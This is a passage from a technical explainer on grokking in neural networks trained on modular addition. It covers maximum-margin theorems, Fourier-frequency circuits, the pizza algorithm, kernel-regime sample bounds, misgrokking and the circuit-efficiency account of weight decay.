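With the same L2,3 norm, the network can use all 35 cosines, each with weight 1/35. The correct answer still gets 1, but every wrong answer gets −1/70, so the smallest gap is 71/70. Using all the frequencies leaves the average gap unchanged and makes the smallest gap 259 times larger.

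This comparison doesn't yet exclude a network that omits just one or two frequencies, but Morwani and colleagues show that a maximum-margin network must use every frequency. In such a network, all wrong answers to a given pair (a, b) have the same logit, so the logit for c must equal some number F(a, b), plus γ* if c is the correct answer. As a function of a, b and c, this γ* term contains every frequency, much as a one-hot vector does. A single-frequency neuron can contribute only its own frequency to the part of the logits that depends on all three numbers, so if no neuron had frequency k, the γ* term would lack that frequency.

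The same calculation gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. The bonus contains all nonzero frequencies at equal strength, so the cubed norms of the neurons at each frequency must add up to the same share of the budget, 2/(p − 1). One frequency may use eight large neurons and another fifty small ones, as long as these totals are equal.

### Why the proof needs the L2,3 norm

The neurons combine freely because a neuron of norm r contributes r³ to the average class-weighted margin and uses r³ of the norm budget. Under the plain L2 norm, it contributes r³ but uses only r², so larger neurons contribute more per unit of budget. Splitting a fixed L2 budget evenly over N neurons, rather than giving it all to one, divides the average class-weighted margin by √N, a factor of almost 17 for the 280 neurons of the construction at p = 71.

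The network with the best average margin under the uniform distribution is now a single neuron that gives the same output for every input. Its margins are very unequal, so the uniform distribution can no longer be part of a certificate pair. Morwani and colleagues remark that one can still compute the best neuron norms when the exponent differs from the order of homogeneity, but that the flexibility needed to equalize the margins is gone.

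This affects the answer as well as the proof. Take p = 71 again, with eight neurons per frequency as before, but only the seven frequencies 1, 20, 23, 26, 30, 32 and 34. The sum of the seven cosines is 7 for the correct answer and at most 1.70 for a wrong one. A direct calculation gives these normalized margins, relative to the network with all 35 frequencies:

| Frequencies used | L2,3 margin | L2 margin |
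|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 |

Under the L2 norm, the seven-frequency network has a clearly larger margin than the all-frequency network in the proof. It has a fifth as many neurons, so each can have √5 times the norm and about 11 times the output, which more than offsets the lower sum of cosines. The all-frequency network therefore does not have the largest L2 margin, and the theorem does not establish which network does.

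Edelman and colleagues describe L2,3 as the natural norm for quadratic activations in the same technical sense that L2 is natural for ReLU. In both cases, the norm's exponent matches the network's order of homogeneity, which is 2 for a two-layer ReLU network without biases. But ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights whatever the activation, so an experimenter training a squaring network has to choose the theorem's L2,3 penalty deliberately.

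The argument depends just as much on the square activation. Squaring produces only one term that combines a and b, the product u(a)v(b), so the average reduces to a short sum over frequencies. ReLU combines its inputs in more complicated ways, and no equally simple formula is available. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, a 2026 paper on arithmetic with noisy labels, accordingly cites the theorem as showing that the cosine solution is exact for quadratic activations.

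The proof also requires the full table of pairs. The squared terms vanish because b takes every value for each a, and different frequencies cancel for the same reason. On a random 30% of the pairs, both cancellations are only approximate. The theorem therefore identifies the best network for training on the full table, but doesn't establish whether the same network is best for a subset.

The width condition is probably less important. The construction needs 4(p − 1) neurons, but Morwani and colleagues do not show that a smaller network would fall short of γ*.

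### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers mod p. Their neurons raise the sum of their inputs to the power k, which makes the network homogeneous of order k + 1, and they use the matching L2,k+1 norm. The maximum margin is

γ* = 2·k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2)·(p − 1)·p^((k−1)/2)),

which for k = 2 is the formula above. Again each neuron has a single frequency, its k input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency appears.

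The proof follows the same steps. After averaging over the table, only the product of all k input weights and the output weight remains. Because this product multiplies k + 1 strengths, spreading a neuron's energy evenly over K frequencies divides its contribution by K^((k−1)/2). The divisor is √K for two inputs and K for three, so mixing frequencies reduces the contribution more as the number of inputs grows.

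The width grows much faster, because expanding the cosine of the whole sum of k inputs gives 2^k products, and each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons. Covering all frequencies takes 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons. At p = 47, that is 184 neurons for two inputs, 2,944 for four and 11,776 for five. Li and colleagues note that this bound may not be the tightest.

Some of this growth comes from the type of network. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks with polynomial activations on a broader class of tasks that includes adding k numbers, and they also find that the width must grow exponentially with k. They construct deeper networks that avoid this growth by combining the inputs one after another, or in neighboring pairs over about log k layers. A different activation also helps. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*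 (2025) gives a two-layer network of only 2p sine neurons that handles any fixed number of inputs. Its first layer adds up the angles and the sine turns the total into the required wave, so the network does not need to build any products.

### Parity and other groups

Morwani and colleagues apply the same method to sparse parity. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k relevant numbers in the list. Each neuron again raises its weighted sum to the power k, and the norm is L2,k+1. Averaged over all inputs, a neuron's contribution is proportional to the product of its output weight and its weights on the k relevant numbers.

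For a fixed norm, this product is largest when all k + 1 factors have the same size. Every active neuron in a maximum-margin network therefore gives the irrelevant inputs zero weight and the relevant ones weights of equal size. The signs of these weights must also combine so that the neuron pushes the output toward the correct label. A width of 2^(k−1) is enough to build such a network. Parity has no frequencies to choose among, but margin maximization still favors concentrated weights, here on the relevant inputs instead of a single frequency. Li and colleagues point out that adding k numbers mod 2 is a parity problem.

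Modular addition and the permutations of five objects are both examples of groups. A group is a set whose elements combine under a rule that allows every step to be undone. Irreducible representations generalize waves to other groups. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken into smaller ones. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a representation whose matrices are rotations of the circle.

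Morwani and colleagues prove the analogous theorem for groups whose irreducible representations are real and which meet one further condition. Each neuron of a maximum-margin network uses only one of these representations, and the network as a whole uses all of them except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every group element.

The proof needs an extra step because representations have different dimensions. If all wrong answers have equal weight in the class-weighted margin, a neuron's largest possible contribution falls as 1/√d, where d is the dimension of its representation's matrices. For permutations, the maximum would then be reached only by the one-dimensional sign representation, which only distinguishes even permutations from odd ones. A network built from it alone cannot answer most questions correctly, so there would be no certificate pair.

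Morwani and colleagues solve this by weighting different kinds of wrong answers differently, so that all the nontrivial representations tie. Modular addition doesn't need this, since all its frequencies tie under equal weights. The further condition on the group ensures that the weights are positive, and it holds for permutations of up to five objects. With five objects, the six nontrivial representations have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the construction uses 1,190 neurons. For some other groups, the method yields maximum-margin networks in which only some representations appear, though each neuron still uses just one.

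*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later derived single-representation neurons for every finite group without using margins. It analyzes gradient flow on the full table with squaring neurons, using an approximation of the loss that is accurate while the logits are small. Starting from random weights, each neuron almost surely converges to one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. Apart from constants, the approximate loss is the negative of the class-weighted margin with equal class weights, summed over the table. Early in training, gradient descent on the cross-entropy therefore increases the same quantity that singles out one-frequency neurons in the margin proof, even with no penalty on the weights.

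## How closely do trained networks match the maximum-margin solution?

The theorem describes the maximum-margin network, but gradient descent might stop at one with a smaller margin. Morwani and colleagues therefore trained networks under the theorem's conditions and measured their margins. At p = 71, they used 500 squaring neurons (the proof needs 280), trained on all 5,041 pairs and applied an L2,3 penalty with λ = 0.0001. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps and doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to offset the vanishing gradient. The normalized L2,3 margin rose toward the predicted maximum of about 0.00046.

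The weights also took the predicted form. Morwani and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's Fourier power at its strongest frequency. These shares varied at the start of training and were almost exactly 1 by the end. The neurons were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies, which the theorem allows but does not require.

Gradient descent also brought a network of 2,000 squaring neurons close to the predicted maximum margin on the permutations of five objects. Each neuron ended up with weights from a single irreducible representation. Representations of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the proof's construction, which gives 2d³ neurons to a representation of dimension d (2 for the sign representation and 432 for the six-dimensional one). A network of 40 neurons trained on sparse parity, with four relevant inputs out of ten, also approached its predicted margin.

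### ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay

Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network of the same width with an ordinary L2 penalty. The neurons again covered the frequencies almost evenly, but the strongest frequency held only about 0.9 of a typical neuron's power. This fraction describes the shape of the weights and doesn't measure how close the margin came to its maximum, because the theorem gives no maximum for ReLU.

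The missing tenth probably comes from the activation. Squaring a wave of frequency k produces only a constant and a wave of frequency 2k, whereas the kink in ReLU produces many multiples of k. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* started ReLU neurons at a single frequency k and found that training added small amounts of 3k and 5k to the input weights and of 2k and 3k to the output weights. The paper also proves that, for large p, the gradient toward the r-th multiple falls off like 1/r². *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reported square waves in ReLU input weights. A perfect square wave has 8/π² ≈ 0.81 of its power on its main frequency, so the weights of Morwani's ReLU network lie somewhere between a cosine and a square wave.

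### Shared input weights and false peaks

The main experiments in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* use 512 ReLU neurons and all 529 sums mod 23. The optimizer is AdamW, with no L2,3 penalty. Unlike the theorem's neurons, each of these neurons applies the same weights to both inputs. After training, the weights show four regularities:

- Each neuron has essentially one frequency.
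- Its output phase is twice its input phase. This is phase alignment for two equal input phases.
- All 11 frequencies occur, and the phases at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle.
- The waves have nearly the same height in every neuron.

The trained network also tolerates a change of activation. When the experimenters replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³ it fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. The reason is that ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the linear half cancels across neurons whose phases are evenly spread. The paper therefore analyzes the simpler squaring neurons in place of ReLU. (Training squaring neurons from the start often went badly, because a few neurons grew much faster than the rest. An L2,3 penalty, which penalizes large neurons more heavily, may have helped Morwani and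 colleagues avoid this.)

Suppose the neurons have equal heights, balanced phases and equal numbers at every frequency. Writing w for 2πk/p, the terms that depend on a neuron's phase cancel within each frequency, which leaves a multiple of

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

Summing over all frequencies turns each cosine into a peak at one answer. Up to a constant factor, the logit for c is

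−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. This is nearly an indicator of the correct sum, but it has false peaks at 2a and 2b. At p = 23 with a = 3 and b = 8, the correct answer 11 gets 10.5, the answers 6 and 16 get 4.75, and the rest get −1. The prediction is correct, and scaling up the weights makes it as confident as desired.

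The false peaks come from the squares of the separate inputs. The maximum-margin construction cancels these squares by pairing each neuron with one whose weights for b have the opposite sign, which a neuron with shared input weights cannot have. For single-frequency squaring neurons with shared weights, the false peaks are half as high as the true one whatever the phases are, so removing them would remove the true peak too. (The same calculation for ReLU gives false peaks about a third as high.)

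If the three waves of each neuron in such a network have equal height, every neuron is still a best single neuron in the sense of the theorem, so the average class-weighted margin is still γ*. In the units above, this average is p/2, but the gap to a false peak is only p/4 when a and b differ. The normalized L2,3 margin is therefore γ*/2, if the shared weights count once for each input, even though the network can have all the visible features of the theorem's solution.

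*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also tests whether the even spread of frequencies and phases is useful. The experimenters built networks from 128 neurons of fixed size at p = 23 and varied only the number of frequencies, keeping the phases evenly spread:

| Frequencies used | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

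Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle was also harmful. Even with all frequencies present, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess. The fully diversified network had the largest gap between the correct logit and the others. This comparison holds the number of neurons fixed, unlike the earlier L2 comparison at p = 71, where seven frequencies did better than 35.

### The pizza algorithm

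Transformers can have the same weakness. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer ReLU transformers on addition mod 59. In a standard transformer, the attention layer decides from the inputs how much weight each of them gets. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with constant attention, which simply averages the two inputs' vectors. They call the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had described the clock, and found that the constant-attention network used a different one, the pizza:

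1. The embedding, a learned table of vectors for the input numbers, places a and b on a circle at angles wa and wb.
2. Attention averages the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the center of the circle, and the direction of this line depends only on a + b. Its coordinates are cos(w(a − b)/2) times those of the point at angle w(a + b)/2.
3. The ReLU layer doubles the angle, which gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| times the point at angle w(a + b). Without this doubling, the two ends of the line would look like different answers.
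4. The output weights compare the result with the angle wc, so the logit for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's logit is just the second cosine. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one of its three main circles at a time, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They established the doubling in step 3 by running the ReLU layer on all possible inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later described the layer's computation as numerical integration, in which many neurons with different phases together approximate an integral over the phase that contains the doubled wave.

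The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm weak on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the center. The network's three main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44. If a and b differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. Using several frequencies therefore helps the network handle pairs that are weak at one of them. It answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues also found three fainter circles that work well on the pairs where the main circles are weak, but contribute little to the final predictions. They conjecture that these circles form early in training and that weight decay later prunes them.

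In the squaring network with shared weights, the same factor appears squared. Each network applies the same weights to both inputs and adds the results before the nonlinear layer. The theorem assumes neurons with separate weights for a and b, so the pizza algorithm does not contradict it.

The logits and the first layer give conflicting evidence on whether standard attention avoids the pizza. In Zhong and colleagues' standard transformer, the correct logit depended much less on a − b, which fits the clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at the inputs to all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together and found the pizza's disc of midpoints in both kinds of transformer, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation. The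 effect of separate input weights is clear. A network without attention that received the two embedded numbers side by side, with separate weights for each, used four dimensions about equally, which is enough to keep the positions of a and b apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that equal input phases produce the disc and independent phases produce the four-dimensional shape.

### Most hidden activity does not depend on the sum

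Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the share of the variance in the neurons' activity that depends on a + b alone. They point out that this share is only 2/5 even in the maximum-margin network, although that network computes a + b.

The number follows from expanding the square. With A and B for the two input angles of a neuron, phases included,

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B.

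The four waves have squared heights 1, 1, ¼ and ¼, which sum to 2.5. Only the first wave depends on a + b alone, and it accounts for 1/2.5 = 2/5 of the total. The wave in a − b accounts for another 2/5, and the waves in a alone and b alone account for the remaining 1/5. In the maximum-margin network, the output weights combine the neurons so that the other three waves cancel.

For single-frequency ReLU neurons, the same calculation gives only about 0.11, because the linear half of ReLU contributes nothing that depends on a + b alone. In the one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained at p = 31, the share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy on unseen pairs increased from zero to above 90%. So a low share is not evidence that a network is far from the maximum-margin form.

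### A few frequencies instead of all

The largest mismatch is in the number of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56, and Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network relied mainly on three of 29. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) also found only a few strong frequencies in one-layer transformers that learned addition mod 97 (*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*).

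Their transformers for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, but they may still have used only a few waves. Multiplication mod a prime becomes addition if one lists the nonzero numbers as successive powers of a suitable number, and a single wave along that list spreads over all the ordinary frequencies.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced the difference to the architecture. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies for addition mod n. Adding either a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. ReLU and L2 regularization are therefore not enough to produce sparsity, which agrees with the even spread in Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network.

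A handful is enough for a reasonable margin. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the logits are sums of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, the gap between the correct answer and every wrong one exceeds δm with probability at least ρ whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

At n = 113, the gap has at least an even chance of exceeding a tenth of the correct logit with four random frequencies, and half of it with twelve. The required number of frequencies grows like ln n, as did the number in the networks with embeddings that McCracken and colleagues trained. But in their analysis, as in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, reaching the largest margin still requires every frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the switch to a few frequencies occurs.

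One possible reason is that with extra layers, a network needs a larger L2 norm to produce the same output using more frequencies. A ReLU network with one-hot inputs, one hidden layer and no biases is homogeneous of order 2, so it can spread the same total strength over many frequencies without a larger L2 norm. A trained embedding or a second hidden layer raises the order to 3. If each frequency then has its own weights in every layer, spreading the strength equally over K frequencies reduces the output at a given norm by a factor of √K. The same trade-off applies to squaring networks under an L2 penalty.

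On this account, ordinary weight decay would favor a few frequencies in networks with embeddings, and the theorem predicts every frequency because it uses a different norm and has no embedding. The calculation does not predict how many frequencies a transformer will use, because it leaves out attention and the pizza factor, which weakens networks with very few frequencies.

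## Why does a small-norm solution answer sums it has never seen?

The maximum-margin theorem assumes that the network trains on all p² pairs, which leaves no new sums to test it on. When the training set includes only some of the pairs, a network can fit them with waves or by memorizing the answers, but only the waves give the right answers for the remaining pairs. A preference for small weights therefore explains generalization only if the small-norm networks that fit the training pairs also get most of the other pairs right.

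In *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues announced what was, to their knowledge, the first proof that fewer than order p² pairs can be enough for a network to generalize. Their fuller paper, *Why Do You Grok?*, proves that a network of squaring neurons needs a constant fraction of all pairs as long as it behaves like a fixed kernel, whereas one that fits the data with small weights needs a fraction that shrinks as p grows.

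### Why a fixed kernel does little more than memorize

Early in training, a network can often fit its data with only a slight relative change in its weights. Its output is then almost a linear function of that change, which is called the kernel regime. The kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights at x and x′, computed at the starting weights. The network's prediction for x is its initial output plus a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xᵢ) to the training examples. Training sets only the coefficients, because the random starting weights fix the similarities.

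The lower bound comes from a symmetry. We can rename the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers in the addition table, each with its own arbitrary shuffle. Because the inputs are one-hot and the starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, this only swaps interchangeable weights. The network's expected error is therefore the same on the true table as on every shuffled one, so it equals the average error over all the shuffled tables.

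A kernel method cannot do well on every shuffled table. With n training pairs and p logits, its predictions are combinations of np functions that do not depend on the training answers, so the same np functions have to work for every table.

We can write a table as p³ numbers, with a 1 wherever c is the answer to (a, b) and a 0 elsewhere, then subtract the average, 1/p. The result sums to zero along each of its three axes, which leaves (p − 1)³ independent directions. The shuffled tables spread evenly over these directions, so on average np functions capture at most np/(p − 1)³ of a table's squared length, or roughly n/p².

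The bound in *Why Do You Grok?* says the same in a slightly looser form. Relative to a predictor that always outputs zero, the expected squared error over the whole table is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p²)·exp(2/(p − 1)).

At p = 97 with 2,050 training pairs, a kernel method can reach no error below 0.767. A lookup table that stores the 2,050 answers and outputs 1/p everywhere else has an error of 0.774, so a kernel method can barely improve on memorization. To reach half the error of a predictor that always outputs zero, it needs at least 48% of all pairs.

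Memorizing, however, is easy in the kernel regime. The paper proves that in a single-output version of the task, the kernel of a randomly initialized network can fit any consistent training labels once the width exceeds roughly n/p, up to a logarithmic factor.

The lower bound concerns squared error, which can be large even when every prediction is correct. If a network outputs 0.1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, its relative squared error is 0.81 and its accuracy is 100%. *Why Do You Grok?* conjectures that a similar bound holds for accuracy but does not prove it. Its conference version adds that AdamW, unlike gradient descent, is not known to behave like a kernel method early in training.

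In the kernel regime, the fixed set of functions prevents generalization. The symmetry cannot be the cause, because it holds throughout training, under both gradient descent and Adam. Outside the kernel regime, a network's features change in response to the training answers, so it can build different waves for each shuffled table.

### From small weights to correct answers

For networks that have left the kernel regime, *Why Do You Grok?* measures size by the largest absolute weight, because AdamW tends toward solutions where this is small. The argument is easiest to follow in the single-output version of the task, where the network receives a, b and c and should output p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise. There are p³ possible inputs.

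The first half of the proof bounds the squared error of every network of width h that fits n random triples exactly with no weight larger than R. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is a multiple of R⁶h²p/n. It holds because networks with small weights can fit only a limited range of random labelings, as measured by the Rademacher complexity, so a network that fits many real examples is unlikely to have done so by coincidence.

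The second half shows that a network can compute the true rule with small R. A network of 8p neurons built from waves, with no weight larger than 1, computes the whole table exactly. A wider network, with h neurons, has room for k ≈ h/(8p) copies of this construction. A squaring neuron's output scales with the cube of its weights, so dividing the weights in each copy by ∛k keeps the total output the same. The largest weight is then R ≈ (8p/h)^(1/3), which makes R⁶h² about 64p² at any width.

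The wave network also fits the training triples, so the network that fits them with the smallest maximum weight has an R no larger than the wave network's, even if the two look nothing alike. Its squared error is therefore at most of order p³/n. Always predicting zero gives an error of p, so the relative error is at most of order p²/n. Somewhat more than p² of the p³ triples are thus enough to make the relative error small, whereas a kernel method needs a constant fraction of all p³.

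For the usual task with p logits, the margin takes the place of the exact fit. The theorem covers networks whose width is at least 8p and at most a fixed multiple of p, and whose normalized margin, measured with the largest weight, is of order p. The wave construction reaches such a margin, since it outputs p for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Every network of this kind that fits n random pairs has an error rate of at most about

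√(p^(5/3)/n),

again up to constants and logarithms.

The exponent 5/3 comes from how much random noise the weights can tolerate. A network that keeps its predictions under noise takes less information to specify, and a PAC-Bayesian bound turns this into a guarantee for unseen examples. Noise of size σ on every weight shifts the logits by about √h·σ³. With a margin of γ, the predictions therefore survive noise of size about (γ/√h)^(1/3), which grows like p^(1/6) when h and γ are both proportional to p. For weights no larger than 1, the number of examples needed grows like the number of weights divided by σ². The network has 3hp weights, which is proportional to p², so the number of examples needed grows like p²/p^(1/3) = p^(5/3).

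If constants and logarithms are ignored, the scaling looks like this:

| p | All pairs | p^(5/3) | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 9,409 | 2,050 | 22% |
| 113 | 12,769 | 2,640 | 21% |
| 433 | 187,489 | 24,800 | 13% |
| 613 | 375,769 | 44,200 | 12% |

These figures show how the number of pairs required grows with p, but they don't guarantee a particular error rate for any given p. With exactly p^(5/3) pairs, the bound on the error rate is 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes a hundred times as many pairs, which is more than the p^2 pairs in the whole table unless p exceeds a million.

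The number of examples needed may also grow more slowly than p^(5/3). One pair with its answer determines p triples, so the p² triples of the single-output version correspond to only about p pairs. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* proves that about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, suffice for any two-layer network with a small fixed number of sine neurons that fits them, whatever its norm, because it has so few weights. The paper also proves that learners that treat all answers symmetrically need at least order p examples, because they cannot tell apart two answers that never occur in the training set.

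### Experiments on sample size and the kernel

*Why Do You Grok?* trains squaring networks at six primes from 113 to 613, with between 2p^1.5 and 2p^(5/3) training pairs, and reports that the best test accuracies support the p^(5/3) scaling. In further runs with 2p^(5/3) pairs, the networks generalized at p = 113, where this is 41% of the table, and at p = 433, where it is 26%, although larger primes took more steps.

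These runs also test the assumption about small weights. Training used gradient descent with a tiny penalty, 10⁻²⁰ times the size of the largest weight, and the largest weight did not grow with p. The single-output task used a stronger penalty, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, and gave the same result. Without any penalty, a few weights in that task grew with p, which the paper treats as unimportant to the overall behavior.

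Transformers need a similar amount of data, although the theorem does not cover them. At p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking within 40,000 epochs on 10% or 20% of the pairs, late generalization on 30 to 50%, and immediate generalization on 60% or more. Results for one prime are not enough to estimate an exponent, but the threshold is close to the 21% in the table. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a small training set, 1,882 pairs at p = 97, because its models generalize without the delay when trained on larger ones.

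More direct evidence that margins matter comes from varying the weight decay. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* did this for wide two-layer networks with sine or ReLU neurons. Over a moderate range, more weight decay led to larger normalized margins on the training data and to higher test accuracy. With too much, training accuracy fell and generalization got worse. (The paper ignores the worst 0.5% of training examples when it measures the margin, since rare outliers often dominate the minimum.)

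*Why Do You Grok?* tests whether the early fit happens in the kernel regime by recomputing the kernel from the current weights during training and measuring its distance from the initial kernel. The distance was negligible until the network had fitted its training set, then became much larger, by orders of magnitude in the single-output task. One-layer transformers showed the same pattern with both gradient descent and AdamW.

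This timing matches the theory's prediction, but it does not by itself show that the fixed kernel causes the poor test accuracy. Changing the scale of the starting weights is a stronger test. A network that starts with very small weights has to enlarge them a lot before it can fit anything, which takes it out of the kernel regime before it can memorize. Shrinking the starting weights narrowed and eventually eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, although it also slowed training.

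None of these results proves that gradient descent, starting from random weights and training on part of the table, will reach a small-norm solution. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove part of this for p of at least 101 and a wide enough ReLU network. They choose a particular training set of nearly half the pairs and show that accuracy on the rest rises from zero to one while every training pair stays correct. But their proof starts from specially constructed weights and uses normalized update steps instead of ordinary gradient descent.

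### Misgrokking

In modular addition, moving from the kernel solution to one with a large margin improves test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues constructed a case in which the same move destroys it. Their model is a diagonal linear network, which sorts inputs of d numbers into two classes by the sign of

Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²)·xₖ.

This is a linear classifier with effective weights wₖ = uₖ² − vₖ², but training adjusts u and v. For a given wₖ, uₖ² + vₖ² is smallest when either uₖ or vₖ is zero. The squared L2 norm of u and v is then the sum of the absolute values |wₖ|, which is the L1 norm of w. A small L2 penalty on u and v therefore favors a small L1 norm of w, and so favors classifiers that use few inputs. For example, w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w = (½, ½, ½, ½) both have L2 norm 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2.

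When the starting weights are large and equal, the network first reaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to the L2 norm of w, which is its kernel solution. Weight decay later moves it toward the largest margin relative to the L1 norm, though here too the proof guarantees only a KKT point. The data determine whether the late solution is better than the early one.

In one experiment, each input had d = 100,000 entries of +1 or −1, and only k = 3 of them determined the class. Standard bounds guarantee that the L1 solution generalizes from a number of examples of order k² ln d, which is about 100 here. For the L2 solution, they require a number of order kd, or 300,000. The network quickly fitted its 256 training examples but failed on new ones, and much later its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

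For the opposite case, Lyu and colleagues separated the two classes by a wide gap of 25 along a random direction, which involves every input slightly. They added Gaussian noise of size 1 to every input and trained on 32 points. The early solution reached 100% training and test accuracy. After much longer training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. They call this drop misgrokking.

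A rough calculation shows why the L1 norm is so harmful here. The true classifier is a random direction of L2 norm 1 in 100,000 dimensions, so its L1 norm is about 250. It gives every point a margin of at least 12.5, half the gap, but this is only 0.05 per unit of L1 norm. With just 32 training points, some of the 100,000 inputs will match the labels well by chance. Averaging the best 100 of them gives a classifier with L1 norm 1 and a margin of about 0.4 on every training point. Per unit of L1 norm, this classifier has about eight times the margin of the true one, even though it is built mostly from noise.

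A small norm helps a network generalize only when a small-norm network can compute the true rule. The wave construction shows that this is possible for modular addition, because its largest weight does not have to grow with p. Once p is large, no network of similar width and margin can fit a table of random answers. If one could, the p^(5/3) bound would make most of the unseen answers predictable from the seen ones, which is impossible when the answers are independent.

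## Why would weight decay favor a generalizing circuit over a memorizing one?

A network can memorize its training pairs and compute sums with waves at the same time, since both mechanisms raise the correct logits on those pairs. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues work out what weight decay does to such a mixture. They call each mechanism a circuit, and one circuit is more efficient than another if it produces larger logits with the same parameter norm. Their explanation of grokking has three ingredients:

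- A generalizing circuit exists that gets both training and test pairs right, alongside a memorizing circuit that gets only the training pairs right.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

The network memorizes first because that is faster. Once training accuracy is perfect, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy and a smaller norm still lowers the penalty. The loss keeps falling as norm moves from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, because this both increases the logits and reduces the total norm. Test accuracy rises once the generalizing circuit affects the logits on unseen pairs more than the memorizing one does.

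The first ingredient depends on the task. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition mod 97 with the inputs and answers renamed at random. They also trained networks on random tables with no known rule, in which each answer still appears once in every row and column. In all 30 runs on the renamed addition tables, the networks memorized the training pairs and then generalized. In the 24 runs on the random tables, the networks also fitted their training pairs, but their final test accuracy was below 0.14%, worse than the 1% expected from random guessing.

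### A toy model with two circuits

To test whether the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues use a model that reduces each circuit to a single strength, w_G for the generalizing circuit and w_M for the memorizing one. On training pairs, both circuits add to the correct answer's logit, which equals w_G + w_M. On test pairs, the memorizing circuit adds to a wrong answer's logit instead, so the prediction is correct only if w_G is larger than w_M.

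Let P_G and P_M be the norms that the two circuits need to produce a logit of 1. In a homogeneous network of order κ, a logit of w requires a norm of w^(1/κ)·P. Weight decay then penalizes

w_G^(2/κ)·P_G² + w_M^(2/κ)·P_M².

The cross-entropy depends only on w_G + w_M, so we can fix this sum at 1 and look for the split with the smallest penalty. With P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the penalties are:

| w_G | w_M | Penalty, κ = 1 | Penalty, κ = 3 |
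|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For κ = 1 the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M². It is smallest when adding a little strength to either circuit would raise it by the same amount. This requires 2w_G = 8w_M, so the generalizing circuit gets 80% of the strength and the memorizing circuit gets 20%. For κ = 3, each additional unit of strength in a circuit adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty is smallest when one circuit has all the strength.

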